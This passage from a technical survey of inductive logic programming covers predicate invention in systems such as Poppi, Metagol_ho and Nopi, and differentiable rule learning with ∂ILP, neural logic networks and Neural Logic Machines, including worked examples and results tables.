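Adding the rule f(A,B) ← reverse(A,B) gives a larger program. If this program covers any positive example, the new rule must be the one that covers it, because that rule has no connection with inv. The definition of inv is therefore unnecessary, so the larger program cannot be the smallest solution and Poppi can skip it. Popper's earlier version of this constraint applied only if no predicate from the head of a rule appeared in the body of a rule, so it never applied to programs with invented predicates.

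In the robot test, Poppi could move the robot 16 steps with ten atoms by inventing a predicate for four steps and using it four times. Popper needed a single rule of 17 atoms. Poppi was much faster, but the set-up exaggerates the difference. Cropper and Morel designed the task to reward invention and limited rules to five body atoms, so Popper could not express the longer plans. Popper quickly reported that there was no solution, but they recorded its time as the full two minutes. They add that Popper still found no solution in time when they raised the limit to 24 atoms.

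On Cropper and Morel's ten list-processing puzzles, which don't need predicate invention, Poppi's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of Popper's, but it usually took longer. For example, it took 91 seconds instead of 48 on finding a duplicate, and 25 instead of 16 on computing a list's length. Cropper and Morel write that Poppi always took less than twice as long. This is true of the slower puzzles, where the difference matters more, but their table has exceptions among the quickest ones, such as testing whether an element is in a list, which went from 0.2 to 0.7 seconds.

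Poppi also tests programs that a person would recognize as equivalent to ones that have already failed, because its constraints compare how programs are written rather than what they do. For example, when learning to move a robot eight steps to the right, it may invent a predicate for two steps and try "two steps, one step, one step", which fails because it moves the robot only four steps. Poppi will still try "one step, two steps, one step", which moves the robot the same distance.

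### Inventing parts for higher-order predicates

A higher-order atom can take predicates as arguments, while an ordinary atom takes only objects. For example, map(A,B,f1) is true if applying f1 to each element of the list A gives the list B. A learner that has map in its background knowledge only needs to invent f1.

Cropper, Morel and Muggleton use this to decode messages in which every letter has moved one place along the alphabet:

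```
decrypt(A,B) ← map(A,B,decrypt1)
decrypt1(A,B) ← char_to_int(A,C), decrypt2(C,B)
decrypt2(A,B) ← prec(A,C), int_to_char(C,B)
```

The invented predicate decrypt1 converts a letter into a number, and decrypt2 subtracts one and converts the result back into a letter. Without map, the program also has to take the list apart, put it back together and call itself on the rest of the list. With at most two atoms in each body, this takes seven rules.

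They estimate that the search space contains about 10^21 programs for the seven-rule version and 10^13 for the three-rule version, although their formula gives a figure closer to 10^12 for the latter. Both estimates count only the background predicates as symbols. Counting the target and invented predicates as well, as in the grandparent table, gives about 4 × 10^27 and 10^14, which makes the advantage of map even larger.

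Even when supplied with map, the original Metagol cannot invent the predicate R that map applies. It passes any atom about a background predicate to Prolog, and Prolog cannot prove map([1,2,3],[c,d,e],R) when R has no definition yet. An extended system, Metagol_ho, uses the definition of map to break this atom into three smaller problems, R(1,c), R(2,d) and R(3,e). It can then invent a definition of R that solves them.

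In four experiments, Metagol_ho was more accurate and faster than Metagol. One task was to learn a chess strategy that advances every pawn to the far side of the board without moving the other pieces. Metagol_ho approached 100 per cent accuracy after about six examples and typically took less than two seconds. Its program had three rules. Metagol could not find the equivalent first-order program, which had twelve rules, within ten minutes. On the task of removing the last letter from each word in a list, Metagol_ho reached 100 per cent accuracy after two examples, while Metagol found no solution.

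The gain depends on the search method as well as on having a short program. HEXMIL_ho, which applies the same idea with an answer set solver, failed on the decoding task even when the researchers reduced the alphabet to ten letters and the messages to three. It has to consider every object that might fill a variable, so its search grows with the number of objects in the examples. On the task with word endings, its accuracy began to fall with more than 14 examples because it ran out of time.

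A person also has to supply map and similar predicates. Cropper, Morel and Muggleton would like the learner to invent these too, but in 2019 they had only preliminary work suggesting it could.

### Inventing with negation

Some concepts require the learner to invent a predicate and then negate it. Cerna and Cropper (2024), in *Generalisation Through Negation and Predicate Invention*, take an example from Zendo, a game in which players guess a secret rule about arrangements of coloured pieces. If the rule is that all the cones are red, their system Nopi learns:

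```
f(S) ← scene(S), not inv1(S)
inv1(S) ← cone(S,P), not red(P)
```

The invented predicate means "there is a cone that is not red", and the first rule requires that to be false. The invention is necessary if the background has no predicate that already summarizes the cones. Suppose a program could negate only background predicates such as red, and it correctly accepted a scene whose cones were all red. Its derivation would rest on facts about particular pieces in that scene. Those facts would all remain true if someone added a blue cone, so the program would wrongly accept the new scene.

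Negation can make Popper's pruning constraints discard correct programs. Adding a rule normally makes a program more general, but if f requires inv1 to be false, adding a rule for inv1 means that more scenes satisfy inv1 and so fewer satisfy f. Nopi tracks whether each invented predicate is under an odd or even number of negations and reverses the direction of pruning when the number is odd. It excludes programs that use the same predicate in both ways, but Cerna and Cropper prove that it can still express every concept that ordinary layered negation can.

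Nopi reached 100 per cent accuracy on 22 of 23 tasks about Zendo, graphs, sets and basic concepts such as leap years, and 92 per cent on the other. Popper, which had the same background knowledge and could negate the given predicates but not invented ones, never exceeded 82 per cent. On the all-red task, Popper scored 55 per cent with four rules about the contact, size and position of pieces. The reversed pruning also sped up learning. Nopi took 31 seconds to learn the symmetric difference of two sets, for instance, but 72 seconds when it could discard only the exact program that had failed.

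Cerna and Cropper chose these tasks because they expected negation and predicate invention to help. On a separate set of tasks that needed neither, Nopi did worse than Popper. Cerna and Cropper attribute this to Nopi's larger search space, which makes it search far more programs to find the same answer.

### Why invention is still hard

Neither Nopi nor Poppi can determine in advance whether a task needs predicate invention, which Cerna and Cropper name as the main limitation of their work. A learner will miss the definition of cyclic if it never invents predicates, but always trying to invent them will waste time on tasks that don't need it, such as checking whether an element is in a list. *ADVENT* (2026) makes the decision a separate step, prompting a language model for new predicates only after a check has found the background knowledge insufficient.

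A learner that invents a predicate has to decide how many arguments it takes. A one-argument predicate meaning "is a parent" would be useless for defining grandparent because it doesn't record whose parent. The order of the arguments creates more duplicates. A predicate for "B is a child of A" works as well as one for "A is a parent of B", and a predicate with three arguments has six such versions. In one older approach, the user declared each invented symbol with its arguments and types, which, as Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues remark, "rather defeats the point". Metarules fix the number of arguments in advance. Poppi can choose the number itself, but its published tests cover only inventions with one or two arguments, to keep the comparison with Metagol fair.

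Learners that solve many tasks must also choose which inventions to keep. A good one can greatly shrink the search. If parent is already in the background knowledge, grandparent takes a single rule, and the bound on the number of programs drops from 2,097,152 to 128. But if a learner has to invent parent while keeping ten irrelevant predicates from earlier tasks, the bound rises to about 165 billion.

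Metagol_DF first tries to solve each task in a set with a single rule, adds the solutions to the background knowledge, and then attempts the remaining tasks with one more rule. This worked much better than solving the tasks one at a time, because later programs often reused earlier ones. However, Metagol_DF keeps every solution, and as the collection grows, irrelevant predicates begin to slow the search. A later system, Forgetgol, removes some of what it has learned, which reduces the search space and the number of examples required. According to Cropper and colleagues, another system, Playgol, generates random training tasks instead of relying on a user to provide them, solves what it can, and saves the solutions for use on the real tasks.

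Other systems reorganize knowledge outside the learning task. CUR²LED groups similar objects and relations before learning begins and turns each group into a new predicate. Knorf rewrites programs that a learner has already found, replacing repeated parts with invented predicates. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues report that Knorf at least halved the number of atoms in the background knowledge and improved later learning.

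A person can also choose the intermediate concepts. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses Popper to learn rules for robots. The user lists the targets in order, and each definition Popper learns becomes background knowledge for the next. The resulting hierarchy resembles one produced by invention, but none of its predicates is invented by Cropper and Morel's test. The paper divides the task because the size of the search would make a single program for the whole task difficult or impossible to learn.

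Games are a hard test for automatic predicate invention. The official rules of Connect Four, for example, define a winning line in terms of rows, columns and diagonals. A learner that sees only recorded games could express the rules without these concepts, but its program would be much longer. In their 2021 survey of the previous decade's research, Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues wrote that existing methods were not powerful enough to do well on a collection of such games, and that progress on them would be a major advance.

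Even a successfully invented predicate may be hard to reuse. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a meaningless name also makes it harder to see where else a predicate might apply. King observes that traditional methods have often produced predicates with no clear meaning. He expects language models to help by proposing names and definitions, but describes this as "a research programme rather than a completed result". He adds that a formal check can show only that a new predicate is consistent with the stated premises. Experiments are needed to test whether it corresponds to a real regularity in nature.

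## Learning rules by gradient descent: differentiable inductive logic programming

Metagol and Popper search through programs one at a time. Gradient descent can't search that way because it can only move in small steps. Evans and Grefenstette therefore built ∂ILP (differentiable inductive logic programming, where ∂ denotes a partial derivative), which uses all the candidate rules at once and gives each an adjustable weight. Training increases the weight of rules that help to predict the examples. If training goes well, almost all the weight ends up on one program, which a person can read.

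### From a template to candidate rules

∂ILP needs a hand-written program template for each task. The template lists the invented predicates, the number of arguments each one has, and T, the number of rounds of forward chaining. ∂ILP defines the target predicate and each invented predicate by a pair of rules, so the program template also contains two rule templates for each of these predicates. A rule template specifies how many variables the body may contain beyond those in the head, and whether the body may use the target and invented predicates or only the background ones.

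∂ILP then generates every rule that fits. Every rule body has exactly two atoms, no rule mentions a particular object, and no predicate has more than two arguments. ∂ILP drops duplicate rules, rules whose head also appears in the body, and rules whose head contains a variable missing from the body.

Suppose the task is to learn connected from three arrows that lead from a to b, from b to c and from c to d. For the first rule, the template allows no extra variable and only edge in the body. There are four possible atoms, edge(X,X), edge(X,Y), edge(Y,X) and edge(Y,Y), which form ten pairs if an atom may appear twice. Two of the ten leave out X or Y, so eight rules remain. For the second rule, the template allows an extra variable Z and requires connected in the body, which gives 58 rules. The correct program is one of the 8 × 58 = 464 combinations:

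```
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y), edge(X,Y)
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), connected(Z,Y)
```

The repeated atom in the first rule is there only to fill the second place in the body. Invented predicates can, in principle, split up longer rules and definitions with more than two rules, but the template has to provide those predicates.

Some of the 464 combinations have the same meaning. For example, if connected(X,Z) replaces edge(X,Z) in the second rule, the program still derives the same atoms. This overlap can be large. In an example from *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (Tiwari, Gray and colleagues, 2026), cheating may spread from one student to others along ten possible links between friends, each expressed as a rule. The 1,024 ways to switch these rules on or off lead to only ten different sets of cheaters. Programs with the same conclusions fit the labelled examples equally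 well, so two successful runs of ∂ILP may return different programs.

Each combination of a first rule j and a second rule k has a weight W[j,k], which can be any number. The softmax function turns the weights into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of (j,k) = e^W[j,k] / (sum of e^W over all combinations)

If all 464 weights are equal, each combination has a probability of about 0.2 per cent. If one weight is 10 and the others are 0, its combination has a probability of 98 per cent.

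Weighting the two lists separately would need only 8 + 58 = 66 weights. Evans and Grefenstette tried this first but gave it up because training kept getting stuck on harder tasks. With separate weights, the system has to merge the two rules' conclusions by keeping only the larger value for each atom, which loses information about the other rule.

### Soft forward chaining

Every ground atom has a soft truth value. At the start, background facts have the value 1 and all other atoms have 0. Each round of forward chaining then updates the values in four steps:

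1. For each candidate rule, multiply the values of the two body atoms. If the extra variable could stand for several objects, take the maximum over them.
2. For each combination of two rules, take the larger of their two values for each atom.
3. Average these values over all combinations, weighted by the softmax probabilities.
4. Join the result y with the atom's previous value x by the probabilistic sum, x + y − xy.

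Evans and Grefenstette illustrate the first step with the rule r(X,Y) ← p(X,Z), q(Z,Y) and two objects, a and b. Suppose p(a,a) is 1.0, p(a,b) is 0.9, q(a,b) is 0 and q(b,b) is 0.8. To find the value of r(a,b), the system tries both a and b for Z:

r(a,b) = max(p(a,a) × q(a,b), p(a,b) × q(b,b)) = max(1.0 × 0, 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.72

To illustrate the other steps with the connected task, suppose the correct combination has a probability of 0.8. The other 0.2 belongs to a combination with the same first rule but a useless second one, connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,X), connected(Y,X), which applies only if a point has an arrow to itself.

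| Round | connected(a,b) | connected(a,c) | connected(a,d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

Both combinations derive connected(a,b) in round 1, so its value is 1. Only the correct one derives connected(a,c) in round 2, so that atom's value is 0.8. Round 3 derives the same atom again, and the probabilistic sum raises its value to 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.96. This increase comes without new evidence, so the value can't be a probability in the strict sense, although Evans and Grefenstette interpret these values as probabilities.

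After T rounds, the system compares each example atom's final value, v, with its label. The cross-entropy loss is the average over all examples, where a positive example contributes −ln(v) and a negative one contributes −ln(1 − v). The positive example connected(a,d) has a value of 0.64, so it contributes 0.45 before averaging. Its value is the square of the correct combination's probability, 0.8, because the derivation uses the recursive rule twice. If that probability rises to 0.9, the value becomes 0.81 and the contribution falls to 0.21. Gradient descent calculates such effects for all the weights at once by differentiating the loss back through every round.

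### Three ways to compute "and"

Multiplication is one of several operations, called t-norms, that extend "and" to numbers between 0 and 1. In a t-norm, the order of the inputs doesn't matter, raising an input never lowers the result, and combining any number with 1 leaves it unchanged. Evans and Grefenstette compared three t-norms. The table shows what each gives for x = 0.3 and y = 0.4, and how strongly the result responds to a small change in each input.

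| t-norm | Formula | Result | Gradient for x | Gradient for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | xy | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Gödel | min(x,y) | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product t-norm passes a gradient to both atoms, while the Gödel t-norm passes one only to the atom with the lower value. The Łukasiewicz t-norm passes no gradient if the two values add up to less than 1, which is common early in training, when the probability is spread over hundreds of combinations. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) notes that the Łukasiewicz gradient is zero on as much as half of its domain but large elsewhere.

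On 20 test tasks, the product version did better than the Gödel version on ten, equally well on nine and worse on one. The Łukasiewicz version failed in every run on five tasks, including cyclic, which the other two solved every time.

The gradient of the product xy with respect to x is y, so x gets almost no signal when y is close to 0. *sLTN* (2026) points out that this effect can compound when a formula multiplies many values. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a matrix method that amounts to the Łukasiewicz t-norm, which keeps its gradient only when the values of the n body atoms add up to more than n − 1. With ten atoms, for example, the average value must be above 0.9. Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026), in *ANDRE*, use a weighted average that leans towards the smallest value. When they put products back into their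 system, its average accuracy on data with uncertain truth values fell from 0.92 to 0.76. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) still uses the product for "and", with the probabilistic sum for "or".

A similar choice arises when combining the old and new values after each round. Evans and Grefenstette first took the maximum, but this impeded the flow of gradients, so they switched to the probabilistic sum, x + y − xy, where x is the old value and y is the new one. Its gradient with respect to y is 1 − x, which shrinks as x approaches 1. Purgał, Cerna and Kaliszyk (2022), in *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming in High-Dimensional Space*, returned to the maximum because they ran 25 rounds, over which the probabilistic sum made gradients vanishingly small.

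### Reading off a program

Training starts from random weights and takes 6,000 steps. At each step, the system picks one set of facts, such as one of several graphs, and a random sample of its examples. Evans and Grefenstette then test the learned weights on facts not used in training.

To extract a readable program, they apply the softmax and keep every rule whose probability is above 0.1, a threshold they call arbitrary. With correct labels, a run that doesn't get stuck puts all the probability on a single choice for each predicate, so the threshold makes no difference. If the probability stays spread out, the extracted program may behave differently from the weighted mixture that made the predictions.

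### What ∂ILP invents

The programs that ∂ILP learns for even numbers show how closely its inventions depend on the template. The background contains only zero and succ, the "next number" relation, and the examples are the numbers from 0 to 10. If the template provides an invented predicate with two arguments, ∂ILP can find the familiar program in which that predicate means "two further on". If the template provides one with a single argument, ∂ILP learns this program instead:

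```
even(X) ← zero(X)
even(X) ← pred1(Y), succ(Y,X)
pred1(X) ← even(Y), succ(Y,X)
```

Here pred1 means "odd", and the two predicates define each other. This version is also much easier to learn. All 200 runs from different random weights succeeded, compared with 48.5 per cent for the version with two arguments.

For cyclic, the task of finding points that lie on a loop of arrows, ∂ILP trained on two small graphs and then had to classify the points of a third. One of the programs it found was:

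```
cyclic(X) ← pred(X,X)
pred(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
pred(X,Y) ← pred(X,Z), pred(Z,Y)
```

The invented predicate means "connected". ∂ILP found a definition in all 200 runs, even though it had no examples of connected points, only labels for which points lie on a loop.

However, the template already specified one invented predicate with two arguments, as well as the number of extra variables in each rule. ∂ILP had to learn which predicates go in the rule bodies and how their variables connect. Metagol and Poppi, by contrast, determine the number of invented predicates during the search.

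### Fizz-Buzz

Fizz-Buzz is a children's counting game in which players replace multiples of three with "Fizz" and multiples of five with "Buzz". For Fizz, ∂ILP saw only the numbers from 0 to 6, and its template provided two invented predicates. One solution was:

```
fizz(X) ← zero(X)
fizz(X) ← fizz(Y), pred1(Y,X)
pred1(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), pred2(Z,Y)
pred2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

The predicate pred2 means "two further on", and pred1 uses it to define "three further on". Evans and Grefenstette tested the program only on 7, 8 and 9, which would be weak evidence that a neural network was correct. But anyone who reads the program can see that it starts at zero and moves up in threes, so it is correct for every natural number.

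Buzz would need more invented predicates, so the researchers simplified the task by adding facts for "two further on" and "three further on" to the background. ∂ILP then had to invent only one predicate, "five further on", by combining the other two. It had two positive examples, 0 and 5, and eight negative ones.

They contrast this with a dense network that the programmer Joel Grus describes in *Fizz Buzz in Tensorflow* (2016), a blog post written as a spoof job interview. Grus trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on the numbers from 101 to 1,023, written in binary, and tested it on 1 to 100. Ten of the 100 answers in his printed output are wrong. For example, the network gives "fizz" for 32 but not for 21. Evans and Grefenstette report that this kind of network failed to generalize correctly in every run.

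The contrast is real, but the two systems learned different tasks. The network had to choose among four answers, including "fizzbuzz" for multiples of fifteen, and wasn't given any information about which number follows which. ∂ILP was given the succ relation, a template with the right number of invented predicates, and separate tasks for Fizz and Buzz.

Evans and Grefenstette write that ∂ILP is "doomed to generalise", because its rules can't mention particular numbers. This prevents it from memorizing examples one by one, but a general rule can still be wrong. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) gives an example from a newer system, γILP, which learned these rules for Fizz:

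```
fizz(X) ← zero(X)
fizz(X) ← succ(Z,Y), fizz(Y), succ(Z,X)
```

In the second rule, X and Y both come straight after Z, so they are the same number. The rule amounts to "X is Fizz if X is Fizz", and the program accepts only zero.

### Results on 20 tasks

Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP on 20 small tasks about arithmetic, lists, family trees and graphs. They gave ∂ILP and Metagol 24 hours each on an ordinary workstation. ∂ILP solved all 20 tasks and Metagol solved 17. Metagol failed on two graph tasks, "connected" and "cyclic", and on a family task about whether two people are related. In each case, it applied a recursive metarule to data containing a loop, and the search never ended.

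This count makes ∂ILP look more reliable than it was, because a task counted as solved even if only a small share of runs found the answer. The next table gives the percentage of 200 runs, each starting from different random weights, that had almost no error on new data. The last column gives results for the version that joins rounds by taking the maximum.

| Task | Target and invented predicates | ∂ILP | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Maximum |
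|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cyclic | 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Even, inventing "odd" | 2 | 100 | 44 | 52 | 34 |
| Grandparent | 2 | 96.5 | 61 | 0 | 96.5 |
| Length of a list | 2 | 92.5 | 59 | 6 | 82 |
| Even, inventing "two further on" | 2 | 48.5 | 28 | 6 | 20.5 |
| Buzz | 2 | 14 | 35 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Fizz | 3 | 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 5.5 |

The figure for Buzz is uncertain, because the paper's table gives 14 per cent and its text gives 30 per cent. *Logical Rule Induction and Theory Learning Using Neural Theorem Proving* (2018), which tests another neural method on the same tasks, lists ∂ILP's result as 35 per cent, the figure for the Gödel version. The method it tests succeeded in 70 per cent of runs on Buzz and in all runs on even with "two further on", but it also succeeded in only 10 per cent on Fizz.

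Failed runs end in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change can improve even though a better set exists. Evans and Grefenstette don't consider this a serious problem, because a user can train many times and keep the run with the lowest loss on the training data. If each run has a 10 per cent chance of success, 29 runs give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. This works if the run with the lowest loss also gives the right program, which isn't guaranteed, since Purgał and colleagues found runs that made correct soft predictions but whose extracted rules were wrong.

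The tasks are no longer a demanding test. In the comparison that included γILP, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro found the expected rules for every task when given all the facts.

### How much the template contributes

Evans and Grefenstette argue that their templates specify less of the solution than Metagol's metarules do. For even numbers, a metarule fixes the position of each variable and the form of the recursion, while a rule template gives only the number of extra variables and the kind of predicate allowed. They still call the need for templates the key weakness of ILP systems, including their own. They tried generating templates automatically, starting with the simplest, and running them in batches on a large cluster. This replaced human effort with what they describe as a massive amount of computation.

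Purgał and colleagues measured how much the templates matter. They reran ∂ILP with the right number of predicates for each task but with the same general template for all of them, so the system also had to find the structure of each definition. They compared this with their own version, which has 150 templates, nearly all for invented predicates, and weights each body atom instead of each combination of rules. The table shows the percentage of runs that produced a correct program. The first column repeats the original results, which Evans and Grefenstette measured by the error of the soft predictions.

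| Task | ∂ILP, original templates | ∂ILP, general template | Version with 150 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | 100 | 0 | 19 |
| Grandparent | 96.5 | 0 | 38 |
| Length of a list | 92.5 | 0 | 25 |
| Fizz | 10 | 0 | 91 |
| Buzz | 14 | out of memory | 61 |

The soft predictions in the second column also failed on these tasks, so the different measures don't explain the zeros. Most of the original success on cyclic, grandparent and length therefore came from the template. The even-numbers task did better, at 70 per cent.

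The results for Fizz and Buzz are more encouraging, especially since the 61 per cent for Buzz is on a harder version of the task, without the facts about "two further on" and "three further on". Extra invented predicates usually slow down a symbolic learner, but gradient descent seems to benefit from them. On multiples of six, Purgał and colleagues got no correct program in 10,000 runs with three templates, the minimum for the task, but succeeded in 60 of 100 runs with 50 templates. The programs learned this way are harder to read because they contain many invented predicates.

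They also found that the number of predicates to learn does not predict difficulty well. Their system learned Y = X + 2 in 99 per cent of runs but Y = X + 4 in only 4 per cent, although the second needs just one more predicate. They attribute this to predicates that link two variables through a third, such as "two further on", because the gradient has to pass through every possible value of the third variable. *Rule Learning by Modularity* (2022) reports similar trouble with published implementations of ∂ILP and a related system, where learning the expected predicate for a toy example was "a highly non-trivial task".

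### Wrong labels

A wrong label adds to the loss of the correct program but doesn't rule the program out. To test this, Evans and Grefenstette moved a share of the examples between the positive and negative sets and kept these errors fixed throughout training. The table gives the mean squared error on new data. A system that always answered 0.5 would have an error of 0.25.

| Task | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
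|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected edge | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| Member of a list | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| Less than | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| Connected | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.250 |
| Son | 0.065 | 0.171 | 0.400 |
| Predecessor | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.425 |

With 10 per cent of labels wrong, ∂ILP did almost as well as with clean data on five of the six tasks. With 30 per cent wrong, it did no better than the constant answer on three of them. Performance worsened first on Son, the only one of the six tasks that uses an invented predicate. The test left out harder tasks such as Fizz and Buzz, where most runs fail even with correct labels.

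### Rules over images of digits

Soft truth values also let ∂ILP take its input from a neural network. Evans and Grefenstette used a network they had already trained to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. For a picture of a 2, the network might give image(2) a value of 0.8, and image(4) and image(5) 0.1 each. ∂ILP uses these values in the first round of forward chaining, alongside the facts about zero and succ.

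In the hardest of these tasks, ∂ILP saw two images and a label for whether the left digit was smaller than the right one. One solution was:

```
target ← image2(X), pred1(X)
pred1(X) ← image1(Y), pred2(Y,X)
pred2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Y)
pred2(X,Y) ← pred2(Z,Y), pred2(X,Z)
```

The target has no arguments because it is simply true or false of the two images on display. The invented pred2 is the less-than relation, and pred1 is true of numbers greater than the left digit. Another solution is just as correct but harder to follow:

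```
target ← image2(X), pred1(X)
pred1(X) ← succ(Y,X), pred2(X,Y)
pred2(X,Y) ← succ(Y,X), image1(Y)
pred2(X,Y) ← succ(Y,X), pred2(Y,Z)
```

Here pred2 links each number to the one before it, but only from the left digit upwards. The target is true if the right digit is one of the linked numbers above the left digit. No everyday word describes pred2, so a reader has to trace several rules to see what it does.

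Evans and Grefenstette then held out some pairs of numbers from training. If they held out 2 and 4, for instance, no training example showed an image of a 2 next to an image of a 4. They counted a run as successful if it got at least 96 per cent of the test data right, since a digit recognizer with 98 per cent accuracy classifies both images correctly about 96 per cent of the time. A dense network that took the recognizer's outputs for both images did well when trained on every pair, but got worse as they held out more. ∂ILP still performed well with 70 per cent of the pairs missing, although some runs failed because of their initial weights.

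However, the dense network had to learn the order of the digits from the labels, while the succ facts gave ∂ILP that order. The recognizer had also learned the ten digits from labelled images beforehand, and its weights stayed fixed. For this reason, *Rule Learning by Modularity* doesn't count the result as fully explainable. When Evans and Grefenstette let the system learn part of the link between images and numbers, it sometimes matched digits with the wrong numbers.

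### The memory cost

∂ILP's main practical limit is memory, because it calculates the effect of every combination of rules on every ground atom. For a single target predicate, the amount of numbers it has to store is roughly

n × (2T + 3c) × (number of rule combinations),

where n is the number of ground atoms, T the number of rounds and c the number of objects. With four points, connected and edge have 32 ground atoms, and ∂ILP adds one that is always false. Three rounds and 464 combinations then take about 276,000 numbers, which is trivial. With 100 points there are 20,001 atoms, and the total rises to 2.8 billion numbers, or about 11 gigabytes at four bytes each. Doubling the number of points again would multiply this by nearly eight.

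This is why ∂ILP limits predicates to two arguments. With 100 objects, a predicate with two arguments has 10,000 ground atoms, and one with three has a million. The limit excludes some problems that Metagol can solve, such as a chess strategy that needs three arguments. Evans and Grefenstette also left out the larger standard ILP datasets.

Invented predicates increase the number of weights because each new one can appear in the bodies of all the others. Purgał and colleagues estimate that the number of weights grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of templates. With their general template, Buzz didn't fit on a graphics card with 46 gigabytes of memory. They reduce the problem by assigning weights to single body atoms, and other networks avoid it by building rules without listing all the candidates first.

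## Neural networks that build rules without listing every candidate

∂ILP gives a weight to every combination of candidate rules, and the combinations soon become too many to fit in memory. *Inductive Logic Programming via Differentiable Deep Neural Logic Networks* (Payani and Fekri, 2019) instead gives a weight to each atom that could appear in a rule body, and training determines which atoms to include.

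### A weight for each atom

The switch for atom i is its membership weight, m_i, a number between 0 and 1. If x_i is the atom's soft truth value, the value of the whole body is the product of

1 − m_i(1 − x_i)

over all the possible atoms. An atom with a weight of 0 contributes a factor of 1, so it has no effect. An atom with a weight of 1 contributes x_i, as in ∂ILP. Suppose there are only two possible atoms, with truth values of 1 and 0.2:

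| Membership weights | Factor for the first atom | Factor for the second atom | Value of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 | 0.28 |

The second atom is mostly false, so the body's value is high only if that atom's weight is close to 0. On a positive example, gradient descent therefore lowers the weight. A similar formula, 1 minus the product of the terms 1 − m_i x_i, works as "or" and joins several rules for the same predicate. To allow negation, Payani and Fekri add 1 − x_i as another input for each atom, which only doubles the number of weights.

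The saving is greatest for long rules. In one test, the system had to learn multiplication on the numbers from 0 to 6. The background contained zero, addition and inc, the "next number" relation. One solution was equivalent to this:

```
mul(X,Y,Z) ← zero(Y), zero(Z)
mul(X,Y,Z) ← inc(V,Y), mul(X,V,W), add(W,X,Z)
```

In words, X times 0 is 0, and X times Y is X plus the product of X and the number before Y. ∂ILP can't express this program, because mul and add have three arguments. Payani and Fekri allowed five variables, which gives 280 possible body atoms and about 3.6 million ways to choose three of them. Their network needs only 280 weights per rule. It also learned a recursive program for sorting short lists, in which one rule has six atoms. There are more than 30 billion ways to choose six atoms from the 176 available.

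However, a product with hundreds of factors is hard to train. If all 280 weights started at 0.5 and 270 of the atoms were false, the body's value would be about 0.5^270, which is far too small to produce a useful gradient, so the weights have to start close to 0. ANDRE avoids this problem by using a weighted average, which also did better than products on uncertain data.

Training can also leave unnecessary atoms switched on. If an atom is true whenever the rest of the body is true, removing it changes no prediction, so no gradient pushes its weight down. After training, Payani and Fekri switch off each atom in turn and drop it if the loss stays the same.

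Payani and Fekri also tested the system on four standard relational datasets, scoring it by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. It beat the best rival on three, with 0.97 against 0.95 on mutagenic molecules, 0.95 against 0.89 on matching citations, and 1.00 against 0.90 on who works under whom in the film industry. Without recursion, the film score fell to 0.76. On the fourth dataset, about which professor advises which student, it scored 0.51 against 0.91. Payani and Fekri partly attribute this to the large surplus of negative examples.

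Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, found the system much less reliable on ten tasks about family trees and graphs. On six of these, including "uncle" and "joined by a path of at most four steps", none of ten runs fitted the training data perfectly. They think the system is hard to train because it allows too many forms of program. But they chose the settings themselves and allowed at most one invented predicate and three variables, so the system's designers might have got better results.

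### Neural Logic Machines

Dong, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Logic Machines*, gave up explicit rules altogether. A Neural Logic Machine (NLM) stores each predicate as a table of truth values, with one number for each object, pair of objects or group of three. Each layer of the network computes new predicates from those in the previous layer, in three steps:

1. It matches up predicates that have different numbers of arguments. Expansion adds an argument that makes no difference, so edge(X,Y) becomes a predicate of X, Y and Z. Reduction removes an argument by taking the maximum over all objects, which means "for some Z", or the minimum, which means "for every Z".
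2. It puts the arguments in every possible order, so that edge(X,Z) and edge(Z,Y) are available as well as edge(X,Y).
3. For each group of objects, it feeds all these values into a small neural network, which outputs the values of the new predicates.

For example, a layer can find paths of two arrows by learning to output a high value for X, Y and Z only if edge(X,Z) and edge(Z,Y) are both high. The next layer takes the maximum over Z, which is high if any two-arrow path leads from X to Y. The small network acts as a rule body, and its outputs are in effect invented predicates. Because the same network processes every group of objects, the number of weights doesn't depend on the number of objects.

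A trained NLM can therefore handle larger problems than those it learned from. Dong and colleagues trained NLMs on family trees of 20 people and got perfect results on trees of 100. In the blocks world, where a player moves one block at a time to reproduce a target arrangement, an NLM trained on at most 12 blocks solved every test with 50 blocks, in 84 moves on average. A memory network, which looks up stored facts but has no built-in logic, failed every test even with ten blocks, and ∂ILP couldn't scale to the task.

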